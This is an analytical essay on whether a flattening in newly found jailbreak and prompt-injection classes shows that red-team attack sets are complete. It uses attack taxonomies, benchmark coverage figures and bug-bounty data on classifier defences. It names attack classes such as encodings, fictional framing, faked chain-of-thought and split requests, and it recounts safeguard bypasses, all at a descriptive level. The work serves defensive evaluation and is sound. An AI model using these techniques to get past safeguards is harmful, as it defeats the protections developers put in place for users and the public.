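# Whether a plateau in newly discovered attack classes shows that red-team attack sets cover the attack space

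## What is being counted and what a plateau could mean

Red teaming means attacking an AI system on purpose to learn how it fails. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a terminology guide from the US standards agency NIST, defines it as structured testing, often by adversarial methods, that looks for flaws and vulnerabilities. A red team can be a few employees, a large crowd or, now, AI models. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) helped analyse the results of a competition in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack 13 leading models. At least one attempt succeeded against each model (CAISI, *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*).

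Much of this work concerns jailbreaks and prompt injections. A jailbreak gets a model to produce something its developer trained it to refuse, such as help with a weapon. In a prompt injection, the attacker's text overrides the instructions of the people the model is supposed to obey, which is possible because applications mix trusted instructions with untrusted text. The injection is direct if the attacker types it in as a user, and indirect if the attacker plants it in an email, web page or file that the model later reads. In *SoK*, a survey of prompt injection, Damianakis and Psounis (2026) point out that the two categories overlap but neither contains the other. Making a translation tool write harmless computer code is an injection but not a jailbreak, while a forbidden request to a model with no application around it can only be a jailbreak.

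Red teams sort their successful attacks into kinds. Early on, many successes are new kinds of attack. Later, most repeat a kind the team already knows, and at some point new kinds almost stop appearing. Whether this means the team has found nearly all of them depends on what it was counting.

### Instances, classes, sets and spaces

An *attack instance* is one concrete input, or series of inputs, that makes a model break a rule it should follow. Nobody can list them all. Language models read text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and Damianakis and Psounis put the number of possible 50-token texts at about 10^250 for a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens. Almost none of those texts are attacks. Even among the distinct submissions they collected from two public competitions, where people were trying hard to succeed, only about 2% achieved their objective. But once one text works,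 rewording it can produce many more that work, so a raw count of instances mostly measures how long someone kept rewording.

Red teams therefore count a coarser unit, the *attack class*, which is a group of instances that work in the same way under a stated sorting rule. The number of classes depends on the rule. For example, Damianakis and Psounis offer six classes, 34 techniques or 131 sub-techniques, depending on the level of detail.

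An *attack set is* the collection of known attacks that a developer or benchmark tests against. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of twelve jailbreak attacks assembled by the industry consortium MLCommons. The set includes at least one attack from each of eight categories, and testers apply the attacks to a pool of 264 hazardous requests. MLCommons took the attacks from published research, practitioners' reports and community submissions rather than inventing new ones.

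The *attack space* is much harder to determine. It consists of all attacks that would work on a given system for an attacker with stated access and resources, whether or not anyone has found them. A model has no single attack space, because the attacks that would work depend on the attacker's access. Maple and colleagues assume an attacker who sends a single text prompt and gets no second turn. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that OpenAI trained to attack other models. It can query its target repeatedly, revise the attack after each reply, and often see the probability the target assigned to each token. Against the same system, this attacker has more attacks available than one limited to a single prompt.

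Papers use "coverage" in different senses. Maple and colleagues say that their benchmark covers categories but not every variant within them, so a model could resist the one instance chosen from a class and fail against another. *AutoPI* (2026), which presents an automated method for finding prompt injections, uses the word for the number of distinct ways of building an injection that the attacker can make work. It reports that number separately from the success rate because an attacker can achieve a high success rate with one trick. But a red team with 30 working classes may have 30 out of 31 or 30 out of 3,000, since the count comes without a total to compare it with.

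### A sample of 200 attacks

A *discovery curve* plots the number of distinct attack classes found against search effort, which may be measured in hours, prompts, money or successful attacks. A *plateau* is a stretch of the curve where further effort yields few or no new classes.

Suppose a red team collects 200 successful attacks on one model and sorts them into 30 classes, with each attack in exactly one class. By the end, most classes have turned up repeatedly and a few only once.

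| Times the class appeared | Number of classes | Attacks in those classes |
|---|---|---|
| Once | 6 | 6 |
| Twice | 3 | 6 |
| Three times | 2 | 6 |
| At least eight times | 19 | 182 |
| Total | 30 | 200 |

Statisticians call a class that appears exactly once a singleton and one that appears exactly twice a doubleton. They write the number of singletons as f1 and the number of doubletons as f2. Here f1 = 6 and f2 = 3.

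These counts determine the shape of the curve averaged over all possible orders of the attacks, though not the order in which the attacks actually arrived. A singleton has an even chance of falling outside the first 100 attacks. For a doubleton the chance is about one in four, and for a class with eight appearances about one in 300. Adding up these chances gives the average number of classes still missing at any point. On average, the team has 21 or 22 classes after 50 attacks, about 26 after 100, about 28 after 150, and all 30 after 200. The curve therefore rises steeply at first and then slows, with the last 50 attacks adding fewer than two classes.

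The right-hand end of that chart is nearly flat, and many people would call it a plateau. The classes that keep it from being completely flat are mostly singletons, which contain only one attack each. One class in five is a singleton, and the team could easily have missed its only attack.

Averaging over all orders also idealizes the discovery process. It treats the 200 attacks as if they came in random order, but real red-teamers follow up what works, get bored, copy one another and change tools. Two teams could end with exactly this table but have quite different discovery curves.

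### Four claims that a plateau might support

Someone who points to the flat end of the curve could mean any of the following.

1. **The next-period claim.** The same search, continued for another month at the same effort, will find few new classes.
2. **The remaining-classes claim.** Few undiscovered classes exist in the attack space, whoever searches for them.
3. **The missing-mass claim.** Missing mass is the probability that the next successful attack drawn from the same source belongs to a class not yet seen. The claim is that this probability is small.
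4. **The severity claim.** No undiscovered attack would do serious harm.

The next-period and missing-mass claims concern attacks from one source, this team using these tools against this model. The remaining-classes and severity claims are both remaining-attacks claims, which concern what anyone could still find.

A table of attack classes doesn't record severity, so severity needs its own scale. Anthropic, in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), proposes scoring a jailbreak on four criteria. The first two are how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond tools they already have and how many different tasks it works for, which together describe what they gain. The other two are how much labour it takes to turn the jailbreak into an attack and how easily someone else could obtain it, which affect how soon it could become a real problem. The company's range runs from minor jailbreaks, which unblock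 behaviour that was probably harmless, through narrow harmful ones, to the *universal jailbreak*, a single method that gets a model to answer a wide range of forbidden questions.

Whether a release is safe turns mostly on the severity claim, and each of the other three can be true while it is false.

The next-period claim can be true even when the model is still vulnerable to serious attacks. For example, a red team might test a model with single messages in English, find nothing new for weeks, and correctly predict that the next month of testing will also find nothing new. Someone else could then get detailed help with a chemical attack through a long conversation in another language. The prediction would still be correct, because it covered only single messages in English.

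*GPT‑Red* (OpenAI, 2026) reports a milder case of a new searcher finding a new class. An early version of OpenAI's attacking model found a novel class of direct prompt injection, which the company calls "Fake Chain-of-Thought", with success rates of 95% or more against GPT-5.1. OpenAI does not show a discovery curve for its earlier searches, so we cannot tell whether they had reached a plateau. The case does show that a class can be both new to the developer and highly effective.

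For the remaining-classes claim the counterexample is almost too easy. Let exactly one class remain undiscovered, and let it be a universal jailbreak.

A small missing mass gives little protection when there are many attackers. Suppose one successful attack in 1,000 belongs to a severe, unseen class. A team that collects 200 independent successes has about an 82% chance of missing that class. A crowd that uses the same methods and collects 5,000 successes has a better than 99% chance of finding it, and one find may be enough, because other people can copy a method that works.

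Some of the first three claims can also be true while others are false. If 1,000 undiscovered classes each account for one successful attack in a million, the missing mass is only one in 1,000, but the remaining-classes claim is badly wrong. A next-period claim means little unless it states the amount of effort, because with that same missing mass, a team that collects 50 successes next month will probably find no new classes, while one that collects 5,000 should expect about five.

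A rising curve doesn't prove danger either, because it counts attack classes without measuring the harm they do. Anthropic expects people to find many minor jailbreaks of its models, and a red team could find a harmless new class every week in a system with no severe attacks left.

### Why people want to know

Developers train defences on the attacks they find. OpenAI retrained the model behind the agent in its Atlas web browser after automated red teaming found a new class of prompt injections. It later used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, and reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, a model in that series, now fails on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections. That is a large improvement against GPT-Red, but it is less clear how far it extends to attackers who work differently. Wallace and colleagues themselves warn that models quickly overfit to the attack patterns in a limited training set and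 stay vulnerable to attackers who adapt. A developer could worry much less about this overfitting if the attack set covered every class.

Attack sets are also used to produce scores. Maple and colleagues found that eight openly downloadable models gave unsafe responses to 11.08% of plain hazardous requests and to 18.65% once testers applied jailbreaks. They list deployment decisions and risk management among the uses of such benchmarks. But the 18.65% is an average over the eleven attacks analysed, so it does not reflect any class missing from the set. Damianakis and Psounis found that the agent benchmarks researchers commonly use to evaluate defences test only two to four of their six attack classes. FAR.AI, a research organisation, measures the cost of a reliable jailbreak instead of counting classes. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1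 Pro were each jailbroken for under $300, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks. Cost is closer to what an attacker cares about, but it also depends on which methods the testers knew.

Red-team results matter most when a developer cites them to justify a release. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on 9 June, announced Fable 5 as a model the company had made safe for general use. Part of the supporting evidence came from an external bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for the flaws they find. SecurityWeek reported that it had run for over 1,000 hours without yielding a universal jailbreak. Within days, researchers at Amazon had found a way past the safeguards. Ma (2026) reported that on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from distributing the model to foreign nationals. Anthropic had no reliable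 way to check nationality, so it suspended access for everyone until 1 July.

The bounty result and the Amazon result do not contradict each other, because the bounty had produced no universal jailbreak and no one showed that the Amazon method was universal. People disagreed about severity, which a longer list of attack classes would not have settled. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, says the bypass apparently let researchers extract information useful for cyberattacks. Anthropic calls it minor and says that several weaker models could find the same software vulnerabilities and reproduce the one demonstration of an exploit. Anthropic has an obvious interest in calling it minor, but the comparison with weaker models is the right kind of evidence because it bears on what an attacker would gain.

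### From a plateau to a safety claim

Anthropic also says that making any model fully robust to jailbreaks is probably impossible. A plateau therefore has to support something more modest than "no attacks remain", and even the modest version takes a chain of steps:

1. Someone sorts the successful attacks into classes, under a rule that does not itself create the plateau.
2. The red team records when each class first appeared and after how much effort, and the record shows new classes slowing down.
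3. An analyst uses the counts, especially f1 and f2, to forecast what the same search will find next.
4. Separate red teams compare their finds, and the analyst estimates from the overlap how many classes remain.
5. The developer gives reasons to think the estimate still holds when the search method, the attacker or the target changes.
6. Testers try held-out attacks, which played no part in building the defence or the attack set, and see whether the set already contained their classes.
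7. The developer argues that whatever remains is rare, mild or costly enough for the system to be safe in its intended use.

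## How attacks are sorted into classes, and how the sorting can create a plateau

A taxonomy is the usual tool for sorting attacks into classes. It is a tree that divides attacks into broad categories and then into narrower ones, the narrowest of which are called *leaves*. Whoever draws the tree chooses how many leaves it has, and that choice can flatten the discovery curve or keep it rising, whatever the red team finds.

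### From papers to classes

*Talk is (Not) Cheap* (Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues, 2026), by four researchers at the security company Palo Alto Networks, presents one of the largest recent taxonomies of attacks against language models. The researchers started from 932 papers on these attacks, published between early 2023 and early 2026.

First, a language model (Gemini 3.1 Pro) read each paper and listed every attack the paper named. It was told to skip defences, broad labels such as "adversarial attacks", and anything that involves tampering with a model's training. This produced 6,366 mentions.

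Many mentions referred to the same attack, so the researchers merged spelling variants, aliases and duplicates, and wrote merging rules by hand for more than 50 clusters of names. One rule kept a specific gradient-based method from being merged into the general term "gradient-based". After merging, 2,521 attack groups remained.

The researchers designed the tree themselves, with 507 leaves. Only about 5% of the groups had a name that matched a leaf exactly or closely. For the rest, Gemini compared the group's description with the list of leaves and either chose the closest one or marked the group as fitting no leaf or not being an attack. In total, 2,360 groups went into 401 leaves, and the researchers reviewed and dropped the other 161 groups. The 106 empty leaves represent attacks that the researchers knew from elsewhere or had worked out by asking what an attacker might try, such as an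 injection in a calendar invitation.

Finally, they placed each leaf in a grid of four rows and six columns. The rows are the attacker's possible aims: harmful output, control of the system or its tools, private information, and disruption of the service. The columns are the layers of defence an attack can get past, such as the filter on incoming text. Of the 24 cells, 19 contain at least one leaf.

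The same literature therefore contains 2,521 groups, 401 occupied leaves or 19 occupied cells. A discovery curve could count any of these, and one that counts cells will run out of new ones long before one that counts groups. Papers also mention famous attacks repeatedly, so the 6,366 mentions measure research attention rather than a red team's successes against one model.

### Sorting by mechanism

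The MLCommons benchmark uses a much smaller tree. *A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks* (Maple, Tapwal and colleagues, 2026) describes how the consortium built it. The consortium sorted attacks by one criterion, the way an attacker manipulates a single prompt. It drafted a tree from existing knowledge, then repeatedly placed real attacks in it and revised it wherever an attack fitted two leaves or none, until the tree stopped changing.

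The resulting tree has four families, eight categories and 17 leaves, and Maple and colleagues adopted it unchanged for the October benchmark. The families are small changes of wording, encodings, open attempts to override the rules, and tricks that depend on how the attacker arranges the parts of a prompt. Each attack goes into exactly one leaf, according to its dominant mechanism.

*Guarding the Guardrails* (Giarrusso, Sorokoletova et al., 2025) also sorts attacks by mechanism but has seven families: impersonation, persuasion, privilege escalation, cognitive overload, obfuscation, goal conflict and data poisoning. It refines its tree using 1,364 dialogues in which 48 students at Sapienza University of Rome attacked a small Italian model. Unlike MLCommons, it gives most dialogues several labels. The 185 successful dialogues appear 311 times across the seven families, whereas each would appear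 once under a one-leaf rule.

This difference matters because attackers combine techniques. In the Sapienza data, one pair of techniques succeeded in 6 of 20 dialogues (30%), compared with about 14% overall. *AutoPI* cites a finding that the median prompt-injection template in curated collections spans two classes and three techniques. Under a dominant-mechanism rule, a new combination of known mechanisms never counts as a new class. Seventeen leaves allow 136 pairs, and a curve that counts leaves would stay flat while a red team discovered all 136. The MLCommons tree defers mixtures with no clear dominant mechanism to a later version.

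### Twelve attacks, sorted twice

Suppose a red team finds twelve working attacks on one model, in the order below. One analyst sorts them into broad kinds, and another sorts them by the specific device each one uses.

| Order | Attack | Coarse class | Coarse total | Fine class | Fine total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Misspelled request | Obfuscation | 1 | Misspelling | 1 |
| 2 | Fictional character | Fiction | 2 | Character | 2 |
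| 3 | Encoded request | Obfuscation | 2 | Encoding | 3 |
| 4 | False claim of authority | Persuasion | 3 | Authority | 4 |
| 5 | Another misspelled request | Obfuscation | 3 | Misspelling | 4 |
| 6 | Short story | Fiction | 3 | Story | 5 |
| 7 | Request in a rare language | Obfuscation | 3 | Language | 6 |
| 8 | Appeal to urgency | Persuasion | 3 | Urgency | 7 |
| 9 | Another fictional character | Fiction | 3 | Character | 7 |
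| 10 | Game | Fiction | 3 | Game | 8 |
| 11 | Emotional appeal | Persuasion | 3 | Emotion | 9 |
| 12 | Request broken into pieces | Obfuscation | 3 | Splitting | 10 |

The coarse curve reaches three at the fourth attack and stays there for the remaining eight. The fine curve is at four after four attacks, seven after eight, and ten after twelve. Someone who saw only the coarse curve might have stopped testing after attack 8 and missed the three new devices in the last four attacks.

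The sorting also changes the counts that statisticians use to estimate how many classes are still undiscovered. The fine list has eight singletons (classes with one attack) and two doubletons (classes with two). The coarse list has neither, because its smallest class contains three attacks. For the same twelve attacks, an estimate based on singletons would suggest that many classes remain to be found under the fine list and almost none under the coarse list.

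An even finer rule could put every attack in its own class. The curve would then rise in a straight line and never plateau.

### How sorting flattens the curve

If the list of classes is fixed, the curve of discovered classes goes flat once every class on the list has appeared, however inventive the attackers are. In the Sapienza data, each of the seven families had at least 11 successful dialogues, so a curve of families would already have reached its maximum of seven.

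Giarrusso and colleagues also kept a separate bin, outside the seven families, for attacks that used triggers earlier researchers had found by automatic optimisation. These attacks succeeded in 12 of 51 dialogues (23.5%), the highest rate of any group. The numbers are small, and the separate bin was sensible because "automatic" describes how someone found an attack, not how it works. Still, a report covering all seven families would have seemed complete even though it left out the group that succeeded most often.

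The builders of a taxonomy can also decide to keep revising it until it stops changing. In the February paper, Maple and colleagues stop when the tree needs no new branch and every collected attack fits exactly one leaf. They also require the tree to stay manageable and avoid a flat list with dozens of leaves. Under these rules, the number of classes has to level off before the work ends. This is reasonable for a benchmark, since nobody can compare this year's models with last year's if the categories keep changing, but the resulting plateau is very little evidence of how many kinds of attack exist.

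The MLCommons tree can gain new branches later. When an attack fits no existing branch, the builders look for others that rely on the same trick, to check that a new branch would reflect a recurring mechanism and not an isolated case. If the branch doesn't add enough explanatory power, they remove it or merge it into an existing one. Singletons are isolated cases, so this rule tends to remove the classes that signal an incomplete search. MLCommons (2026) says that taxonomy design "directly governs coverage", which is a good reason to treat coverage as depending on the taxonomy as well as the attacks.

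New attacks can go uncounted even in a long list if some of its leaves are very broad. Iyer and colleagues found 60 such catch-all leaves, each containing ten or more distinct techniques. The largest, for attacks that alter images, contains 126 attack groups, including 40 that counted as new when their papers introduced them. The six catch-alls with the most new attacks contain 179 in total, which add at most six classes to a curve that counts leaves.

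The researchers propose splitting each of those six leaves into four. That would raise the count by 18 without anyone finding another attack.

The same thing happens across the whole tree. After checking for false claims of novelty, the researchers counted 1,133 of the 2,521 groups as new when published. Only 401 leaves are occupied, so at least 732 of those groups did not open a new leaf. Many of them are probably small variations that don't deserve their own class. But the curve of leaves would look the same whether a field produced only variations or its new ideas were placed in old leaves.

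### How sorting keeps the curve rising

Counting names causes the opposite error. GCG, an automated attack method from 2023, appears under 29 different names across 376 papers, and another method, AutoDAN, appears under 11 names across 259 papers. An analyst who counted names would record 40 classes instead of two. The curve would also keep rising as long as new papers on these methods introduced new names, which could hide a real plateau.

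In the twelve-attack example, new names for attacks 5 and 9 would turn both repeats into discoveries and make the fine curve a straight line. Some researchers mistakenly present their own repeats as new. Iyer and colleagues corrected 33 false claims of novelty, five of which were rediscoveries that did not credit the original. They can't detect a false claim if no other paper in the collection contradicts it, so they treat their count of 1,133 as an upper bound. Any trend in the share of new attacks, including the half-yearly one they report, depends on merging repeats with the originals.

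Revisions to a list also create jumps. Executive Offense's *The Arcanum Prompt Injection Taxonomy 1.6.1* announces a release that took the list from 107 entries to 172. The security company CrowdStrike (2026) announced 18 additions to its list on one day in July. An attack may have circulated for months before someone added it to a list. A curve drawn from such releases would be flat between updates and steep at each one, even if people discovered attacks at a steady rate.

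A red team can avoid much of this by keeping every successful attack with its date and re-sorting the whole record whenever the rule changes, because old counts from a coarse list and new counts from a fine one aren't comparable on the same curve. MLCommons did something similar while building its tree, re-sorting all its collected attacks after each revision.

### Whether two people would draw the same curve

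A written rule still leaves room for judgement. Iyer and colleagues had two experts independently classify 115 attacks and measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa. Kappa is the rate of agreement minus the rate expected by chance, divided by the largest possible value of that difference. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

| Level of sorting | Classes available | Same choice | Kappa |
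|---|---|---|---|
| Leaf | 507 | 70.4% | 0.70 |
| Grid cell | 24 | 86.1% | 0.84 |

These figures are respectable for a difficult task, and sorting by cell is clearly more reliable. But the disagreements at leaf level were lopsided. The experts chose different leaves for 34 attacks, and for 29 of these one expert accepted Gemini's choice while the other wanted a more specific leaf. The second expert would tend to sort the same attacks into more leaves. If a red team switched from the second expert to the first halfway through a project, new classes would probably appear more slowly for that reason alone.

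Another limit of kappa is that it measures only whether two people put an attack in the same existing class. It leaves out the decision that matters most for a discovery curve, which rises only when someone decides that an attack belongs in a class not yet seen. With an open list, that means deciding that no existing class fits. A red team that relies on a plateau should have two people make this decision separately and report how often they agree.

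### The same benchmarks at 25% and 80%

Iyer and colleagues used their grid to check what three public benchmarks test. HarmBench tests jailbreaks with 18 attack methods, while InjecAgent and AgentDojo test indirect prompt injection against AI agents. The researchers read the benchmarks' documentation and matched each benchmark's attacks to the grid. Together the three benchmarks cover at most six of the 24 cells, or 25%. Two of those six cells contain only a few methods, and excluding those two cells leaves four, or about 17%. Three further jailbreak benchmarks added no cells.

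The researchers also give a figure of about 80% for the same benchmarks. This is the share of leaves that lie in the cells the benchmarks reach:

| Cell reached by a benchmark | Leaves in the cell |
|---|---|
| Harmful output through obfuscation | 125 |
| Harmful output through persuasion | 108 |
| Harmful output through conflicting instructions | 78 |
| Harmful output through images, audio or video | 53 |
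| Control of tools through indirect injection | 45 |
| Theft of information through indirect injection | 0 |
| Total | 409 of 507 |

The two figures differ because published attacks are unevenly spread across the cells. Three-quarters of all leaves are attacks meant to produce harmful output, the category HarmBench tests. The 25% figure gives every cell the same weight, whether it has 125 leaves or one, while the 80% figure gives more weight to cells in which researchers have described more techniques.

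Iyer and colleagues prefer the lower figure. They argue that service disruption has few leaves because few people have studied it, and that this doesn't make it harmless. This is a good argument against the 80% figure, but weighting every cell equally is also a choice. The benchmarks cover three of four classes if we count only the attacker's aims, and five of six if we count only the layers of defence. However the attacks are grouped, none of the six benchmarks tests service disruption or attacks that work through the model's internals, and knowing this is more useful to a developer than any of the percentages.

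The 80% also does not measure the share of techniques that someone has tested. HarmBench's 18 methods fall in four cells that contain 364 leaves. They can match at most 18 of those leaves, or about 5%.

The last cell in the table has no leaves, and the researchers describe it as a gap in the literature they collected. Yet InjecAgent contains 544 test cases for this kind of attack. Elsewhere in the grid, the researchers note that attacks using video to exhaust a model's resources appear in the papers they collected but ended up in neighbouring cells. A class may therefore be empty only because its attacks were sorted into other classes.

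### When a coarse class is the right unit

A plateau in coarse classes is still the one that matters if a single defence stops every attack in a class, because defenders then don't need to know how many variations the class contains. For example, if an agent's software made it impossible for text from a web page to trigger any action, nobody would need to list all the ways to phrase a malicious instruction on a web page.

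Iyer and colleagues follow this idea in the columns of the grid, defining each column by the ideal defence that would neutralise the attacks in it. For obfuscation, that defence is a model that perfectly decodes every way of representing text, and the column contains 132 leaves. A real filter that decodes one common encoding may do nothing against attacks in a rare language, so the column is far too coarse for that filter.

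It is also hard to say which defence an attack defeats. When the researchers had a second model, Claude Opus 4.6, reclassify 200 of the attacks, it put 39 in a different cell. For 28 of those 39, it agreed with Gemini about the attacker's aim but not about the layer of defence. The layer of defence, which the defenders' reply depends on, is therefore the less reliable part of the grid.

Overfitting is also a problem for defences trained on examples. In one study that *AutoPI* cites, researchers added attacks clustered on two templates to a model's training, and the success rate of an unseen family of attacks rose from 25.7% to 30.7%. This shows that training on one kind of attack may not protect against another, although it leaves open how well a defence carries over within a class. SecAlign's developers trained their defence on two simple types of attack and reported that it also held against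 stronger, unseen ones, but attackers later broke its successor by adapting their attacks to it.

Developers could test the defenders' claim. They would name the defence and the class it is meant to stop, then divide the class into finer types. They would build the defence using some of those types and attack it with the others, and also let an attacker adapt freely within the class. If attacks of the unused types fail about as often as attacks of the types used to build the defence, and the adaptive attacker fails too, the coarse class is a fair unit for that defence. If one type still gets through, it needs to be separated from the rest of the class.

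The adaptive attacker should also spend time on each type of attack separately. *AutoPI* reports that, in tests of Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, a general adaptive attacker had still failed in 60% of scenarios after 150 attempts. When the attacker had to use a single technique, a way of faking the structure of a conversation, it failed in only 36%. The general attacker had left much of that technique unexplored, so its failures were weak evidence that the defence covered the whole class.

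## What records of discovery show over time

To plot a discovery curve, researchers need to know when a red team first found each attack class and how much effort it had spent by then. Ideally, the team would log every attempt, including failures, against one unchanged model. Public records leave out much of this information, which can make a search look more or less complete than it is.

### New attacks in the research literature

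Iyer and colleagues split the 6,366 attack mentions in their collection by half-year and counted how many came from papers that presented the attack as their own. The last column below shows the number of new attacks per paper.

| Half-year | Papers | Attack mentions | New attacks claimed | New share of mentions | New attacks per paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2023 | 3 | 21 | 11 | 52.4% | 3.7 |
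| Second half of 2023 | 42 | 253 | 68 | 26.9% | 1.6 |
| First half of 2024 | 74 | 528 | 101 | 19.1% | 1.4 |
| Second half of 2024 | 120 | 969 | 142 | 14.7% | 1.2 |
| First half of 2025 | 183 | 1,397 | 235 | 16.8% | 1.3 |
| Second half of 2025 | 182 | 1,446 | 259 | 17.9% | 1.4 |
| 2026, to 10 April | 259 | 1,752 | 357 | 20.4% | 1.4 |
| Total | 863 | 6,366 | 1,173 | 18.4% | 1.4 |

The researchers describe the new share as settling at about 18%, which they take as a sign that the field is both growing and maturing. The share has averaged 18% since the start of 2024, but it has risen three times in a row, from 14.7% to 20.4%. That rise is almost four times its standard error if we treat the mentions as independent, so chance alone would rarely produce it. Mentions from the same paper are not independent, so the true uncertainty is larger, but the recent figures show no sign of a further fall.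 The 52.4% at the start is almost uninformative because it comes from three papers.

If the rate stayed at exactly 18%, every further 1,000 mentions would bring another 180 new attacks, so the curve would rise in a straight line rather than levelling off.

The share also depends on how many known attacks each paper mentions. A paper that introduces one attack and compares it with six known ones has a new share of one in seven, or 14%. If the paper compares it with six more, the share drops to one in 13, or 8%, even though the paper still introduces only one attack. Between late 2023 and late 2024, mentions per paper rose from 6.0 to 8.1 and new attacks per paper fell from 1.6 to 1.2. Each change accounts for about half of the fall in the share over that period. Mentions per paper have since dropped to 6.8, which accounts for about half of the recent rise in the share.

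New attacks per paper have been steadier, staying between about 1.2 and 1.6 since mid-2023. This may reflect what gets published rather than an endless supply of attacks. A paper whose only result is a well-known attack is hard to publish, so papers that present attacks will usually contain at least one new one. The figure could stay above one even if each new attack took ten times as much work to find as before, because the table would not include the extra work or the projects that found nothing.

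The last row covers only 100 days, in which papers claimed about 3.6 new attacks a day, up from 1.4 a day in the previous half-year. Charting it as a full half-year would hide most of that increase.

Some or all of the acceleration could come from the way the collection grew. The researchers took their papers from the Promptfoo LLM Security Database, which has no published criteria for including a paper. When they checked the database against the reference list of an independent survey, they found only 8 of the 26 relevant attack papers. The techniques in the other 18 were still in the taxonomy because papers in the collection cited them, which suggests that missing papers are less of a problem for a list of known attacks. They are a problem for counting new attacks over time, because an attack appears in the series only as an old one if the paper that introduced it is missing. A database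 that collects recent papers more thoroughly than older ones would therefore show a rising share of new attacks even if the field had not changed.

### Missed attacks can imitate a maturing field

Iyer and colleagues warn of an error in the other direction. To test the extraction, an expert read 13 of the papers and found 85 attacks with enough detail to count. Gemini had extracted 76, or 89.4%. All nine it missed were lesser-known attacks, even though the papers described them as fully as famous attacks in the same paragraph. The researchers attribute the misses to language models recognising an attack more easily if it appeared often in their training data. New attacks are unfamiliar to the model, so if it misses them more often in later papers, the measured share of new attacks would fall and the field would appear to mature.

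In the second half of 2024, the series has 142 new attacks and 827 mentions of old ones. If the true new share was still 26.9%, as it had been a year earlier, and Gemini missed only new attacks, then the papers contained about 304 new attacks, of which Gemini missed 162. Its overall success rate would have been 86%, close to the 89.4% that the expert measured. The overall success rate therefore doesn't rule out that the whole fall in the new share was an extraction error.

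The researchers give two reasons to doubt this. First, the share rose again after 2024, which would not happen if the extraction were steadily getting worse. Second, papers describe their own new attacks at length, and all nine missed attacks were ones the papers had cited from earlier work.

I find the evidence from the nine misses more convincing, though it comes from only 13 papers. It suggests that the true share of new attacks may be lower than reported, because missing an old attack shrinks the total and raises the new share. If 200 of 1,000 mentions are new attacks and Gemini misses 100 of the old ones, the new share rises from 20% to about 22%. Someone could settle the matter by checking more papers from each half-year and measuring separately how often Gemini misses new and old attacks.

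### One record, three curves

Papers and mentions don't show how much searching anyone did. A red team can log its hours and queries, but the shape of its discovery curve will still depend on which of the two it plots discoveries against. For example, if a team automates part of its work in the second month and loses most of its staff in the third, it may work far fewer hours that month while still running many queries. Its discoveries could then appear to level off when plotted against queries but not when plotted against hours.

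| Month | Hours | Queries | New classes | New classes per 100 hours | New classes per 1,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 10,000 | 12 | 6 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 200 | 40,000 | 12 | 6 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 50 | 40,000 | 3 | 6 | 0.075 |

The discovery of new attack classes continues steadily and then nearly stops when plotted by month. It never slows when plotted by hours, and it slows from the second month onwards when plotted by queries.

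A manager deciding whether to pay for another 200 hours of the same work should look at the curve plotted against hours, while someone worried about an automated attacker with a fixed number of queries should look at the curve plotted against queries. But showing that the classes are running out requires a unit of effort that was equally productive throughout. Queries were not, because a person wrote each one in the first month and a program generated most of them in the second. Hours may not have been either, if the automation made each hour more productive and so hid a real decline.

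### Four defences in one bounty programme

A testing programme at Anthropic raises the same problem with real data. The company's Constitutional Classifiers are models that monitor conversations with a chatbot and block those that seem to seek help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, compare four versions:

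- The last-generation system checks prompts and responses separately.
- The exchange classifier reads each response together with its prompt.
- The two-stage system checks everything with a cheap classifier and sends only suspicious conversations to a stronger one.
- The production system does its first check with a probe, a very cheap detector that reads the chatbot's internal activity.

Participants in a bug bounty tried to find one method that would get detailed answers to eight questions about such weapons. A language model graded the answers, and an answer passed if it got at least half the score of one from a model without safeguards. Cunningham and colleagues call an attack a *high-risk vulnerability* if it passes on more than five of the eight questions. Their *vulnerability discovery rate* is the number of high-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 queries. They leave out queries from users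 whom the classifiers refused 5% of the time or less, since those users may have wanted the access for something else. *Discovery time* is the hours participants say they spent developing a successful attack, and the minimum discovery time is the shortest for each system.

| System | Queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Rate per 1,000 queries | Passed on all eight | Reported discovery time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
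| Last generation | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 | 4 | Average of 27 hours for those four |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 | 1 | 100 hours for that one |
| Two-stage | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 | 0 | Average of 33 hours for all five |
| Production | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 | 0 | 30 hours |

The abstract's figure of more than 1,700 hours of red teaming covers only the production system, which received an estimated 1,736 hours. Anthropic's summary also gives the figure for that system. Cunningham and colleagues report no total hours for the other three systems, so nobody can compare all four by discoveries per hour.

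The 1,736 hours include the time of everyone who found nothing, while the 30 hours in the table are what the only successful participant reported. The whole programme produced just one successful attack, so someone who saw only the 30 hours might wrongly think that any competent attacker could break the system in a week.

The highest minimum discovery time among the four systems, 30 hours, is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a system with more known vulnerabilities has more chances of a quick discovery. If the times of successful attacks followed an exponential distribution with a mean of 30 hours for every system, the quickest of 13 would take just over two hours on average, while a single one would take 30. Cunningham and colleagues prefer the discovery rate for a similar reason, since the other measures depend more on how much red teaming each system received.

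The discovery rate is itself uncertain because it rests on so few discoveries. If the production system were as weak as the last-generation one, we would expect 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities in 198,000 queries, with about a 12% chance of seeing one or none. If it were only as strong as the two-stage system, we would expect 1.7, with an almost 50% chance of seeing one or none. The production system is probably better than the last-generation one, but these numbers can't show that it is better than the two-stage one. These calculations also assume that queries are independent, although participants usually develop an attack over many related queries.

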